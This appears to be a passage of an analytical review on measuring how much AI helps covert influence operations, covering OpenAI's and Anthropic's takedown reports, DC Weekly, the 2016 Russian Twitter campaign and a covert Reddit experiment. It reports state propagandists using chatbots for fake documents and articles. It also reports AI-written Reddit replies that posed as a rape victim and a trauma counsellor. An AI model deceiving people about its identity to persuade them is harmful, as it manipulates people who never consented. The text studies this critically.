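The categories are ranks, so a move from 1 to 2 may represent a much smaller change than a move from 4 to 5, and averaging them makes no sense. A single event can decide the rating. For example, an operation that places one article in a minor newspaper can reach Category 4, while another with a million genuine views on two platforms stays at 3. The rating also describes the whole operation, so an evaluator can't infer AI's contribution from it without knowing which parts of the work the model did.

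### Two operations that used ChatGPT

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations, one from Russia and one from Iran. These cases are more useful than most because OpenAI had information about what the model did in each.

The Russian operators tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They used an invented persona to run a research organisation, the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees produced much of the centre's published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, but they also had it write some fake leaked documents and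 scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists to pitch articles about the war between the United States and Iran. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the emails to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

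Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives OpenAI's ratings:

| Activity | Main use of ChatGPT | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian campaign in Latin America | Internal reports, some fake documents and scripts | 5 |
| Iranian articles | Polishing articles, writing to editors | 4 |
| Iranian comments | Writing the comments | 2 |

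The comments depended most directly on the model and had the lowest rating. The Iranian operators used the same chatbot for both activities, so the model alone can't explain the difference between Category 4 and Category 2. Editors gave the articles a ready audience, which the comments lacked.

OpenAI based its Category 5 rating, the highest it had given to any operation it had disrupted, on a chain of events that began in Peru. The operators reported that they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites a Peruvian outlet that confirmed one such event. A Polish news report on the event then led a far-right Polish member of the European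 Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's supporters from entering Poland.

The operation's most successful episode is poor evidence of uplift from AI. The school event and the politician's reaction are on the public record, but the claim that the fake email caused the event comes from the operators, and OpenAI warns that they took credit elsewhere for things they hadn't done. Even if the claim is true, a person could have written that email in half an hour.

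The Iranian articles are better evidence. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the operators write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to do this a few years ago. He is probably right, since stilted English makes a pitch easy to reject. But nobody has reported how many pitches editors rejected, or how the same writers did without the model. If editors accepted 10% of the pitches written with AI, that would be a fivefold improvement over an unaided rate of 2%, but only a small one over a rate of 8%.

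OpenAI also concludes from 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years that those that place material in real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is plausible, but the Breakout Scale partly builds in this result, because mainstream media coverage is enough to put an operation in Category 4. View counts would be a fairer test. OpenAI says the two October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

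### Operations that avoid a large audience

The scale works less well for operators who don't want to go viral. In April 2025, Anthropic reported on a firm that ran fake personas for paying clients and used Claude to decide when the personas should comment on, like or share other people's posts. Anthropic argued that such operations need new measures centred on "relationship building and community integration". A persona could spend six months in an online group of 300 residents and become the person they ask about local politics. The operation would be in Category 1 even if it changed how most of the group voted.

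*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* takes up this objection and argues that AI will widen the gap between what operations do and what current scales measure. Its proposed framework adds three things that the Breakout Scale leaves out: conversations between individuals and AI systems, how far an operation has become part of a community, and information contained in the models. The last matters if operators publish material for chatbots to absorb and repeat to people who never saw the original.

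This would describe more kinds of operation, but the additions are harder to observe than shares or news coverage. An investigator can count a persona's friends in a group and the replies it receives, but not how many members trust it. OpenAI had this problem with the operation that ran Focus Lens News. It placed the public part at the low end of Category 2 but said it had too little evidence to assess the impact of the covert part, which included attempts to deceive people directly. Another aim of the paper is to assess the uplift from AI, which would still require a comparison with results achieved without AI.

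Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers a use of AI that neither scale would easily capture. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, notes that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. The October operators, by contrast, used ChatGPT on particular articles and reports, which investigators could match with published material. A doctrine might shape hundreds of later posts that the model didn't write, or it might go unread.

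Anthropic tries to judge uplift by asking how AI changed an operation's speed, scale and depth. This works fairly well for hacking. In one intrusion, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, and an expert can estimate how long a human crew would have needed to do the same. When AI helps write a doctrine, an expert can estimate the hours saved, but there is no stolen data to count afterwards. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and novel, so they can't show how often operators use models this way.

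### One website before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack and colleagues, 2025) probably comes closest to measuring how much AI helped a real operation. It examines DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site mostly published copies of other outlets' articles with small changes. It then began using OpenAI's technology to rewrite them.

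After the switch, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, while the survey of 880 Americans found no significant change in persuasiveness. These results suggest that AI increased quantity and breadth without an obvious loss of quality. That would help a site meant to look like a busy newsroom.

The survey could have missed a moderate change, though. If half of the respondents had rated an older article and half a newer one, the smallest difference it had an 80% chance of detecting would have been 2.8 × √(2 ÷ 440), or about 0.19 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that is 4.7 points, about as large as the AI's lead over elite debaters. Several ratings per person would improve the precision somewhat.

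The operators also chose when to adopt AI, so other changes that autumn could have affected the results. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing DC Weekly with similar websites that had not adopted AI. In an invented example, DC Weekly goes from 20 articles a day to 50, a factor of 2.5, while the other sites go from 20 to 30, a factor of 1.5. Dividing 2.5 by 1.5 leaves a factor of about 1.7 that AI might explain. This estimate still assumes that, without AI, DC Weekly would have grown at the same rate as the other sites.

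Publishing more articles doesn't necessarily attract more readers, either. CopyCop, a Russian operation that uses language models to rewrite news, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. According to *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), CopyCop's posts received minimal engagement, yet the French agency that monitors foreign interference considered the operation's visibility very high. Both can be true, because a false story can become well known through reports about it even when almost nobody visits the original page.

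### The Russian accounts of 2016 as a benchmark

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), by Gregory Eady and colleagues, provides a benchmark from before modern language models. The researchers combined survey answers from nearly 1,500 Americans with the posts that could have appeared in their Twitter feeds, then tested whether exposure to Russian accounts was related to later changes in attitudes or voting.

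The study found no meaningful relationship. Just 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans, many of whom already agreed with the posts. In the last month of the campaign, participants' feeds contained an average of about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

These figures suggest that producing more text might achieve little. If AI had doubled the agency's posts, and exposure had doubled with them, the Russian share of this material would have risen from about 3% to 5%. Most of the added exposure would have been among the same few people.

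The study is weaker evidence about those few heavily exposed users. One per cent of the sample is about 15 people, too few to show whether heavy exposure changes anyone. The researchers also measured only one platform and couldn't randomly assign exposure. An effect on a small group, such as the people who turned up to the agency's rival protests in Houston, would not appear in these averages. The study does suggest that a large shift in opinion among ordinary Twitter users is unlikely.

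### A covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich came closer to running an AI influence operation themselves. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used undisclosed accounts to post AI-written replies on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. Neither the forum's users nor its moderators had agreed to this.

The researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies were based only on the post. Community-style replies came from a model trained to write like successful members of the forum. For personalised replies, a model first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' draft paper, reports that personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-style ones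 9%. The human rate was about 3%, so the researchers claimed that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people.

Random assignment makes the comparison between the three kinds of AI reply fairly sound, and that comparison showed almost no benefit from personalisation. The comparison with humans is much weaker. Ordinary users chose which posts to answer and had no particular reason to try hard, so their average includes hurried replies and jokes. The study did not include people paid to win deltas on randomly assigned posts. A delta is also a public gesture by someone who came to the forum to hear the other side, and nobody checked a week later whether their opinion had changed.

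The AI also lied about who it was, and Linch lists invented identities including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A person who told the same lies might have earned more deltas too. Nobody can tell how much of the AI's advantage came from its writing and how much from the false biographies without honest AI replies and dishonest human ones for comparison.

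Linch nevertheless considers the experiment more realistic because it was unethical, since real operators will also lie. That is a good reason to treat the result as evidence of what AI-assisted deception can achieve on such a forum, but the experiment still lacks a human baseline. After the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action and the researchers decided not to publish, so the study was never peer reviewed and other researchers have little to check.

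### Why laboratory strength may not carry over

Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, considers both experimental and field evidence but gives more weight to the field evidence. The experiments suggest that AI persuades at least as well as professionals in narrow tasks, but its visible reach and impact look much smaller than those results would imply. Linch's best guess is that AI's persuasive ability, defined broadly to include building relationships and capturing attention, lies between that of a median person and a median professional.

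Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but regards persuasiveness as the easy part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. A propagandist has to compete with everything else on the reader's phone, competition that is largely absent from paid experiments.

Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million would persuade between about 13,300 and 20,800 people, instead of 10,000. That increase would matter in a close election, but it is limited because the conversation itself costs almost nothing while paying for people's attention uses up most of the saving. The estimate concerns ordinary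 campaigns, and a covert one would also have to replace the accounts that platforms remove.

Influence operations are also limited by how much readers trust the source. The Iranian articles gained credibility from the outlets that published them, and the Burke Institute listed real experts who had never agreed to join. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, people behind the institute's campaign also tried to place fake papers by invented authors on real academic websites. Operators probably wouldn't go to this trouble if fluent text were enough to make strangers believe them.

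The known operations broadly fit these arguments. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed at least seven well-documented campaigns for the research firm Graphika and found that AI had increased speed and scale, while quality stayed low and genuine audiences stayed small. They found broken text, stiff synthetic presenters, and websites where operators had accidentally published their AI prompts, although many researchers had expected AI to make operations more sophisticated. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, is harder to interpret. It had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but little organic engagement. Investigators who rely on comments and shares can't easily tell whether many of the views were artificial or a lot of people watched without responding.

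### Why the effects may be hidden

Investigators are more likely to find operations that leave obvious traces. Researchers can recognise an article as AI-written when someone accidentally leaves a prompt in it. Some Russian operators in the October case were caught partly because they asked ChatGPT to write their reports to their superiors. A team that ran a free model on its own computers and checked its text carefully would leave neither trace.

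The resulting bias could be large. Suppose 80 clumsy operations reach 10,000 people each and 20 polished ones reach 200,000 each. If investigators detect half of the clumsy ones but only a tenth of the polished ones, they will know of 42 operations with an average audience of about 19,000, while the true average is 48,000. Detection can also favor operations with large audiences, because a claim that spreads widely attracts fact-checkers, as happened in Latin America. An operation that reaches millions is hard to hide, though investigators may never discover who was behind it or whether AI was involved.

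Slow adoption could also explain the gap. Operators probably have access to good models, since those in Anthropic's September report used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but they may be using them for the wrong tasks. Chatbots have their largest measured advantage in long conversations with one person, whereas most of the known operations used AI to write posts, articles and paperwork. If operators learn to hold thousands of such conversations at once, their results from 2025 will be a poor guide to what they can achieve. That may be hard, because in the eight-week test with American voters, hidden persuasion in a chatbot moved opinions only about a tenth as far as one open conversation.

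A third possibility is that the effects are real but too small or scattered to see. Imagine an operation that moves one voter in 500 from one candidate to the other. The candidate's share changes by 0.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this by comparing two polls, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need

people per poll = 2 × 0.25 × (2.8 ÷ 0.002)²

or 980,000 people each time. Even then, the change might have had another cause. The same shift could decide a very close election.

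This reply deserves some suspicion, because it can explain any failure to find an effect. The absence of visible change is compatible with many small effects or with none. It does rule out the most dramatic predictions, in which AI lets a hidden group sway large parts of an electorate at will, because an effect of several points across a whole population would be hard to miss.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

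Investigators can estimate how many operations they miss by comparing independent lists, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching them twice:

estimated total = operations on list A × operations on list B ÷ operations on both

If one company finds 30 operations, another finds 20, and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 100. The companies have found 44 between them, so about 56 would remain undetected. The true total would probably be higher, because the companies' lists overlap more than independent ones would. Companies share their findings, as OpenAI did with Meta over the Burke Institute, and both are more likely to catch careless operators. They could correct for the sharing by recording who found each operation first. To measure how much carelessness affects detection, they could, for example, plant harmless test networks of varying quality and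 count how many the investigators find.

Account bans could help measure uplift. When a developer bans an operation, the operation loses access to the model on a known date, but its public accounts often keep posting. Suppose output falls from 60 posts a day to 25, while output from similar operations that kept their access stays level. The model probably accounted for much of the drop. If output hardly changes, the operators either didn't need AI or switched to another model, and a sudden change in the style of their posts might point to a switch. Bans don't happen at random, but they make the model's effect easier to isolate than an operator's own decision to adopt AI does. Developers already know the ban dates, so they mainly need cooperation from the platforms that hold the posts.

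Researchers can test the argument about attention with volunteers. They could place AI-written and human-written messages in an established newsletter whose readers have agreed to take part in research, and post the same messages from unknown accounts. If Simon is right, the AI-written messages should have a clear advantage among the newsletter's readers and very little among strangers who scroll past. If they have no advantage in either place, attention isn't the only problem, and the laboratory results depend on something else about paid conversations.

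To look for scattered effects, researchers would have to repeat Eady and colleagues' study on current operations, linking each person's exposure to changes in that person's opinions. This requires far fewer people than comparing national polls, because researchers can survey the same people twice and compare those with different exposure. It does require data from platforms and a reliable list of the operation's accounts. AI developers could supply some of that list from the posts their models wrote, but it would still leave out any operation nobody has caught.
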